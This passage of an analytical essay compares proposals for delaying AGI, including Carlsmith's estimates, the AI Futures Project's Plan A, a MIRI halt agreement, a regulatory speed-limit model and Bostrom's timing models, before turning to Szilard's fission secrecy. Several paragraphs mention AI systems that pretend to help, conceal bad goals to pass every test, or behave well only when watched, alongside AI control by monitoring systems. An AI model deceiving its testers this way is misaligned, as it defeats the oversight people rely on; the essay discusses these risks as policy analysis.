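Carlsmith's other main distinction is between "red-lighting", or stopping development, and "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. A plan that only stops development is simpler but leaves open how development would restart. Approval is difficult between rival countries because inspectors may need to see secret algorithms to judge whether a system is safe, and each country will suspect them of passing these secrets on. Carlsmith would still prefer a decision at each new level of capability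 to one long pause in which researchers are supposed to solve the whole problem.

Carlsmith puts non-AI existential risk at about 0.1% a year, and the yearly chance that an average living person dies at about 0.75%. A delay is therefore worthwhile as long as it cuts AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people alive now, implies much shorter delays. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce risk that fast for a few years but perhaps not for decades. He criticizes advocates of delay who would wait even when the AI risk was 1% or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk is still falling.

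Better algorithms also limit how long a pause can last. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that an agreement on chips could hold for at least a few years, which are the most valuable for safety research.

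### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes in detail how a longer delay might work. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, and "Plan A" in *AI 2040* is its recommendation for avoiding both. In the new scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. The group calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of" and doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

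According to *Executive summary*, a newsletter's outline of the plan, the two countries begin by declaring their computing facilities and pausing all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo gives the principles behind these rules:

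- Buy time by banning an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.
- Make the research public, including how companies train their models.
- Let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody gets an overwhelming lead.
- Make progress reversible, so that a country that leaves the deal doesn't keep the computing power it gained under it.

The last principle is meant to prevent an overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the slowdown and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The United States and China could each hold a switch that destroys the other's new chips. They could also build new data centers where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

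In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains why it doesn't simply stop development for as long as possible. He argues that agreements between rivals break down. The American and Russian limits on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners also assume that each country hides about 1.5% of existing chips, and they estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become decisive. The two governments in the agreement therefore have to finish the important work before it fails or a secret project succeeds.

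Under the plan, companies in both countries train more capable models in the early 2030s, within a limit that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at the level of top human experts. The plan therefore delays superintelligence much more than AGI, and people live with AGI for years before anyone goes further. The economy still nearly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while everyone gets an income from the proceeds.

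The extra time is mainly for alignment research. Because AI systems might have bad goals, the companies at first keep them in secure data centers and have other AI systems watch them, an approach called control. Researchers then try to make expert-level systems honest enough to trust with research, run vast numbers of them, and use the results to design systems that people can understand or even prove safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years.

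Getting the first trustworthy AI researchers is the hard part. If they only pretend to help, running a billion of them makes matters worse. In a forum reply, one of the planners behind *AI 2040* also concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and regrets not thinking about it more carefully.

The planners put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He also thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continued. These estimates imply that the plan reduces the risk by at least 35 percentage points, or 3.5 points per year of delay, which is 35 times Carlsmith's figure for other existential dangers. The plan easily meets the fourth premise on these estimates, but they come from people who already favor it.

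Publishing the research is the most disputed part. It would let outsiders check for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. In the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of the AI evaluator METR supports the idea but admits that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

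One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that open publication has driven much of the progress in AI and could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting data centers would then be useless, so the commenter would rather treat advanced AI research like nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, and that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress in other ways.

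Another participant would restrict the supply of chips and worry less about algorithms, which might delay AGI by 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo has some sympathy for this, but points out that a data center can be switched off, while an algorithm can't be uninvented. Plentiful chips would also make it practical to use a safer design that needed ten times as much computing power. His preference for restricting algorithms makes sense if governments can really destroy the new chips when the deal fails, but if they can't, allowing more chips is more dangerous than allowing better algorithms.

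### An agreement to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so their agreement would rule out the expert-level systems that Plan A relies on.

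The agreement would measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, took more than the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

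These limits wouldn't last without restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what 10^24 achieves today, and it would need no permission. They therefore propose banning research that advances general AI, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

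| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training more capable general AI | Resumes under a rising limit | Stops |
| New AI research | Public, with limits on its speed | Banned if it advances general AI |
| Human-level AI | Arrives in the mid-2030s and helps with safety | Doesn't arrive during the halt |
| Condition for superintelligence | Researchers have solved alignment | A proven safety field, agreed methods and strong international controls |
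| Expected length | About a decade, longer if necessary | Possibly decades |

Scher and colleagues don't specify the exact conditions for lifting the halt. They suggest that the field of alignment should first have a years-long record of solving problems, that experts should agree on the methods, and that countries should have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored development project. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk, but say it might not be enough.

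The two proposals disagree mainly about how people will learn to make AI safe. Plan A uses AI to speed up safety research, and Scher and colleagues think this is a gamble, because the systems may not be trustworthy or controllable. But if human researchers have to do the work alone, the halt must last much longer, which gives other dangers and secret projects more time to cause harm. Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since researchers would first have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work.

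Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. Starting late is also harder, because once a company has trained a model that can do dangerous things, limiting new training isn't enough, and inspectors have to watch how people use existing models.

### Technology speed limits

The proposals so far assume that AI is probably dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for going slowly when nobody knows whether a technology is good or bad. The model has one firm and one regulator. In each period, the firm chooses how far to scale up the technology, and it can't scale back later. Scaling up benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. People learn which it is partly from using it on a larger scale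 and partly from waiting, because some side effects take time to appear.

The firm's payoff is g(v), where v is the technology's value to society and g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0, so the firm gains disproportionately if the technology is good or bears less of the harm if it is bad. Suppose a good technology is worth 10 to both society and the firm, while a bad one is worth −10 to society but only −2 to the firm. If the chance that it is good is 30%, the expected payoff is −4 for society (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10) and 1.6 for the firm (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2), so the firm goes ahead.

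The regulator can tax the firm or forbid it to go beyond some level, but doesn't know exactly how much the firm likes risk or what private evidence it has. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the highest payoff society can count on, whatever the firm knows or wants. They prove that an adaptive speed limit does this. In each period, the regulator uses the evidence so far to work out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, and makes that level the cap. The firm can do as it likes below the cap.

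The proof starts from a firm that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own choice, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The harder step is showing that the speed limit always does at least this well. If a firm that likes risk stays below the limit, it must have bad news or expect to learn something by waiting. Society has more to lose, so it benefits from the firm's caution too.

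Other rules can give the same guarantee, for instance by paying the firm to go up to the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payment, because a firm that prefers to stop early may know something the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that a regulator would never want to replace partway through.

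A fixed cap can't guarantee more than an adaptive limit, because it is one of the rules the paper's theorem covers, though the paper doesn't compare the two directly. A fixed cap can guarantee much less. Suppose a technology can reach any level up to 10. In each of two periods, every unit is worth 1 if the technology is good and −2 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Conclusive evidence of which it is arrives after the first period. A reckless firm goes straight to any fixed cap, so society loses an average of half a point per unit in each period. The best fixed cap is therefore zero, which is worth nothing. An adaptive limit that starts at zero and rises to 10 after good news is worth 5 on average.

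Now suppose that the evidence appears only if somebody uses the technology at level 1 in the first period. Society learns nothing by waiting at zero, but a small trial that expands after good news is worth 3.5 on average, even though society is stuck with level 1 if the news is bad. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, a total halt is a poor choice, as long as small trials are safe and show what would happen on a larger scale. Small trials of AI may not show this, since a system that conceals bad goals could pass every one.

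Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cover preparation. A bad technology can become good over time, for example if researchers find a way to make it safe, and this change can become less likely at higher levels. The same kind of speed limit is still best. The extended model is close to the second and third premises of the delay argument, with one regulator in place of many countries. But a regulator who can enforce a limit on everyone already has the coordination that supporters of delay hope to achieve.

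The theorem doesn't determine how low the limit should be either. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal and hadn't caused significant harm.

### A date, a test or an institution

A delay can end on a chosen date, when AI passes a safety test, or when countries have built institutions to oversee AI. Governments can easily check a date, but nothing in the four premises favors 2040 over 2035 or 2060. If safety research has stalled by the chosen date, the transition is as dangerous as before, and the world has run other risks in the meantime. Despite its name, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so it isn't really a delay until a date. Alexander writes that if trustworthy AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

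The premises fit a safety test much better, because they make the length of the delay depend on the remaining risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a simple form, in which a company or regulator chooses a "tripwire" capability that requires stronger protections when a model reaches it. Setting the pass mark is harder. In the table of waiting times, the best time to go ahead is when the AI risk is 1.4% if other dangers are small and 30% if they are large. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. A system might also behave well only because it knows people are testing it, so a useful test would have to examine how the system works as well as what it does.

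Delaying AGI until countries can coordinate itself requires coordination, which makes the proposal seem circular, but some agreements require much less coordination than others. Two countries that can't yet judge each other's secret systems might still manage to stop large training runs for three years, and could use that time to build a body that can judge them. Scher and colleagues propose working up to their full agreement in stages for a similar reason. If countries can't manage even the first stage, they gain no extra time to build such a body.

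The four premises best support a delay that ends when AI passes a test, with a new test at each higher level of capability. Institutions are needed to run the tests and stop anyone whose system fails, but they can't make an unsafe system safe just by existing. If a system passed a reliable test before the institutions were ready, the remaining reason to wait would be that people could misuse safe AI, which could lead to war or a permanent dictatorship.

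## The case for building AGI soon, with at most a short pause

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a superintelligence might be able to save many of them. When supporters of delay weigh the harm of waiting, they usually count only the chance that some other disaster destroys civilization first, which may be just a fraction of a percent a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should want to wait if they care only about how long and how well they live. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the answer is less than ten years, and often much less.

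Philosophers call this standpoint "person-affecting" because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Most of Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk took an "impersonal" standpoint, which also counts everyone who might be born later. He leaves the impersonal analysis for another time, along with stranger questions such as whether we live in a simulation.

He compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play. A patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation is still in danger.

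### Forty years against 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence cures aging, so that everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Suppose also that launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once. People can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years if somebody launches it now, and 40 if nobody ever does. Launching gives them more expected years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

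The threshold depends on what people gain if the launch succeeds. If they gain only 20 years, it drops to 33%. If a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest still get 40, the average is 176 years and the threshold is 77%, but nine in ten people would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

The 97% figure is not a recommendation. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable" based on this model, which shows only that life expectancy would rise. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and attempts to change it have side effects, so Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy.

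### When waiting stops being worthwhile

His second model allows for waiting. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the chance afterward (1/1,400, or 0.07%). Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces p. If r is 0.1, p falls by about a tenth of its current value each year. (In the earlier formula for delay, r stood for the risk itself.)

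Now consider waiting for a short extra time, dt:

- The risk falls by r·p·dt. Surviving the launch is worth 1/m1 years, so this gains r·p·dt/m1 years.
- The person lives through the extra time, which gains dt.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m0·dt, and lose a (1 − p) chance of 1/m1 more years. This costs m0·(1 − p)·dt/m1.

The gains equal the cost when r·p + m1 = m0·(1 − p). The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

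p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and if the risk starts at p0, the wait is (1/r) × ln(p0/p*). Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by writing down life expectancy for every possible launch date and finding the maximum. If the risk is already below p*, the best wait is zero.

With a starting risk of 50% and r = 0.1, p* is 0.0243/0.125, or 19%, and the wait is about 9.5 years. Bostrom's own table has 9.4 years because he takes "10% progress" to mean a fall of exactly 10% a year, which makes r slightly larger. On his definition, a starting risk of 50% gives these results:

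| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favor an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, more people die during the wait than the wait saves. Fast research needs only a short wait to make the risk low enough to launch.

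Bostrom admits that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but a much longer figure would barely change the results. If people could expect to live a million years, p* would rise only from 19% to 20%, and the best wait would shorten from 9.5 years to 9.2. Once the gain in lifespan is very large, almost all that matters is the chance of living to receive it. If the gain were only 20 years, however, the best wait would be 20 years.

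The value of m0, the annual death rate, matters much more, and Bostrom's choice overstates the harm of waiting. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, p* is 6% and the best wait is 21 years. A realistic wait is between 9.5 and 21 years, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

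### If humanity's survival is what counts

The wait is much longer for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that takes this approach. As in the earlier formula for delay, the only cost of waiting is the background hazard h, the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe. If the AI risk falls at the rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

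p* = h / (h + r)

With h at 0.1% a year and r at 0.1, that is about 1%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes 39 years to fall that far. The table compares the two standards. Its figures are not Bostrom's or Binder's, but anyone can calculate them from the formulas above:

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive lives to see it | Life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
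|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9.5 years | 19% | 79% | 899 years | 80% |
| In 20 years | 7% | 61% | 807 years | 91% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 38% | 545 years | 95% |

The best dates are 30 years apart because ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, is 25 times as likely as an existential catastrophe.

The 20-year wait in the third row is a possible compromise. It shortens the life expectancy of people now alive by about a tenth and raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 91%. A commenter on the forum version did a similar calculation for a starting risk of 20% and found that purely selfish people should wait eight months, while people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. (The commenter also noticed that one wait in Bostrom's table, printed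 as 14.3 years, should be 31.4, and the formula confirms it.) The case for a very short wait therefore holds only if people give future generations almost no weight, not just less weight than themselves.

### Impatience, caution and a better life

Bostrom then makes the selfish person more realistic, one feature at a time. Each row of this table adds a feature to the row above, with a starting risk of 50%:

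| What people care about | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | None |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting, which means giving less weight to years further in the future, lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a launch could add. The next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, keep most of their value.

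A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait with 10% progress would still be about 3.6 years, because a failed launch would lose the infinitely good life too. A better life also reverses the effect of discounting. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

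The last row accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom estimates this aversion from studies of health choices, but the participants in those studies were not choosing between 40 years of life and 1,400.

He concludes that these changes shift the result without overturning it. That is fair for the middle column, where the wait stays between 7 and 11 years, but not for the last column, where the same changes move the wait between zero and 29 years. The case for a short wait is stable only if safety research reduces the risk by about 10% a year or more, and nobody has measured that rate.

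### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The argument so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom's multiphase model splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI doesn't exist, so researchers have to study weaker systems. The second begins when a developer has an AGI that it could deploy but hasn't. Researchers can then examine the real system in a controlled setting, and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects the risk to fall very quickly at first in this phase, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

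In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and the risk of launching it at once is 50%. Safety research then makes this progress:

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| The next year | 25% | 26% |
| The next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

For people with the preferences in the last row of the previous table, the best pause is 1.3 years. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years. This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

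The short pause follows almost directly from Bostrom's assumed schedule of progress. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because progress slows down at those points in the schedule. Researchers will plausibly learn fastest when they first have the real system, but Bostrom has no data on how long that would last. In this scenario, the careful, briefly delayed launch still has a 26% chance of killing everyone.

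The slogan's case for a pause at the end is stronger than its case for hurrying at the beginning. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If people could have AGI at once, the best choice for those now alive would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch ten years earlier than they otherwise would. That would raise the risk at launch from 16% to 26% and, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, lower humanity's chance of survival from 83% to 74%. In this scenario, someone who cares about future generations should want the pause but not the hurry. Bostrom also thinks that people have less influence over when AGI arrives than over what happens just afterward, which makes the pause more practical too.

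The case for a short pause still depends on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on safety work, but he says that leads are currently only a few months, much less than 1.3 years. The model also has a single decision-maker, who never launches when the expected result is worse than waiting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when enough companies compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

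### Changes in medicine and evidence from tests

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous life is while people wait. Waiting would be more dangerous if weaker AI systems helped people make bioweapons or start wars, and less dangerous if medicine slowed aging without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines the rate of age-related decline falling by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In the scenario where AGI is available now, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates immediately drop to the level he expects after a successful launch. It lengthens to 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

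A commenter on the forum version complains that Bostrom admits how much such medicine would change the result but never estimates how likely it is. Replying to a related comment, Bostrom said that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause late. It could equally be a reason to use existing AI to work on aging before building anything more dangerous.

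The last model adds safety tests. When the first AGI appears, nobody knows how dangerous it is, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, after about two months, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

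With tests, the best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and late after a run of failures. In one scenario, this moves the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, it moves the average launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%, which is still better overall because people wait less. The gains are small because the tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If a dangerous system hid its goals well enough to pass every test, people following this plan would launch it sooner than if they had run no tests.

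### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many concern politics. For example, a recession could make countries more hostile to each other, or a campaign could turn some of its supporters violent. He gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the harms are serious enough to affect how people should design a pause.

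An overhang could make the end of a pause more dangerous than steady progress. Suppose a government stops companies from training larger models, but engineers keep improving chips and algorithms. By the estimate cited earlier, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that continued through a five-year pause, the same chips could do about 180 times as much by the end, and people would face that gain all at once instead of in stages. A 1.3-year pause would allow only a fourfold gain. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model at home. At the same rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one chip in about 11 years.

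These figures are probably too high, since algorithmic progress would slow during a pause. A commenter on the forum version also objects that a real pause would cover chips and algorithms. That would prevent the overhang but require far more intrusive enforcement. It would be simpler to end the pause by raising the limit in steps, as in Plan A, so that unused computing power doesn't cause a jump. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that collapses or ends all at once, but a fairly weak one if the organizers stay in control of how the pause ends.

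A pause could also shift AI development to people who would handle it worse. Companies might move to countries that refuse to pause, or governments might continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, the work might move from civilian companies to the military, where Bostrom expects more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater danger of coups and perhaps less competent safety research.

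How bad this is depends on the chance that the reckless project wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer would launch today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a pause would cut this to 10%. But the pause might let a reckless developer launch first, with a risk of 50%. If the chance of that happening is 10%, the total risk with the pause is 14%, and the pause is worthwhile. If the chance is 25%, the total is 20%, the same as without a pause. Leaving out the national security exemption and inspecting large data centers would both lower the chance, but governments are likely to resist these measures.

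The third serious harm is a loss of credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, they may ignore the next ones too. A commenter grants that a pause in 2023 might have damaged credibility but doubts that one in 2026 would. The worry supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause. But a late pause that lasts longer than one company's lead needs inspectors and an agreement ready in advance, and nobody can prepare those without warning people early.

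Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares it to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides "not today" every day. One commenter suspects that Bostrom's own model has this flaw, because a group that always counts only the people then alive might postpone the launch again each year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the best time to launch depends on the level of risk, and a society waiting for the risk to fall from 50% to 19% gets closer every year. The danger is that people will change the target when they reach it, or won't agree on whether they have. This danger is greatest under a worldwide ban, because no other country would be free to continue.

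For this reason, Bostrom is most comfortable with a company pausing while it is ahead, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He is warier of government moratoriums and international prohibitions, but he does see a use for a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects were level just before they built dangerous systems. Both sides could then suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. He also grants that campaigns for a pause can do good even when they fail, for instance by making governments more willing to pay for safety research.

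### Häggström and other critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper as reckless, though he has long counted Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI. His first complaint is that the restriction to people now alive works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom promote a rush to superintelligence with memorable phrases and then, when anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations until later, when it may be too late.

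When others made the same complaint on the forum, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that philosophers can study piece by piece. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper misleadingly. This is a reasonable defense of the calculations but a weaker one of the wording. The paper states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, but a failed operation kills only the patient, so the comparison isn't appropriate for someone who also cares about future generations.

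Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and ignore most of what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Kulveit likewise points out in the forum discussion that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. That answer covers relatives who are alive now but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he says belongs in the analysis he set aside.

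He has a better reply to the claim that no society makes decisions this way. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now, and many leave large debts to their successors. But a government can value future people less than present ones and still care whether humanity goes extinct, and the earlier calculations show that even moderate concern lengthens the wait by years.

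Two thought experiments on the forum show how odd it would be to care only about the individual deaths in an extinction and not about the extinction itself. One commenter notes that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's existence on a remote chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. Another starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that "risk" can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would treat people very unequally. Both points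 are sound, but neither explains why extinction should count for no more than the sum of the individual deaths.

Other commenters object that the models omit outcomes in which superintelligence leaves most people alive but powerless under a few rulers, or in conditions worse than death. Adding such an outcome would lengthen the best wait, since a failed launch could then be worse for people than death.

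Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. In the forum discussion, Bostrom points out that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision. But he doubts that the real decision about AI will come from a fully legitimate process.

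If people voted on when to launch AGI, those with different life expectancies would want different dates, a conflict that using an average of 40 years obscures. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favors an earlier launch. Under his waiting rule, with a starting risk of 50% and r = 0.1, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch within a month, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait 13 years.

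## Has the order of discovery been changed before?

Proposals to steer, hurry or delay a technology all assume that people can change when it arrives. Several groups have tried. It is hard to judge what difference they made, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, such as how the 1940s would have gone without Leo Szilard.

Groups also differed in what they delayed. Some tried to stop a discovery from happening, or from spreading anywhere. Others only kept it from a rival, or chose not to use something engineers already knew how to build. Only the first kind of delay leaves the ball in the urn, although any of them can give people time to prepare a defense.

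### Szilard and the fission secret

In early 1939, physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share such results privately and stop publishing them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs these events from letters, telegrams and interviews.

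Szilard nearly persuaded physicists to hold back their papers. Leading physicists in Britain, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that a bomb was practical. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's wish.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris held out. In February, Szilard had written that he might send a telegram about secrecy, but none came for eight weeks, and the French published their first result in the meantime. In April, Joliot cabled that he would go on publishing. He and his colleagues believed in open science, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that the Americans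 had already published. The physicists at Columbia University then released their own papers, after holding them for less than a month.

The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared in *Nature* on April 22. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries started official research.

A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, was more successful. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, and a senior colleague asked them to keep the measurement secret. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper that pointed toward plutonium. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published another step toward plutonium without noticing the connection. Protests over that paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals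 printed them. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. The German army was overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

It is much less clear how much this delayed anyone. German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the experimenters' measurement, and the historian Mark Walker argues that the German army rejected graphite because purifying it looked too expensive. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that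 American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

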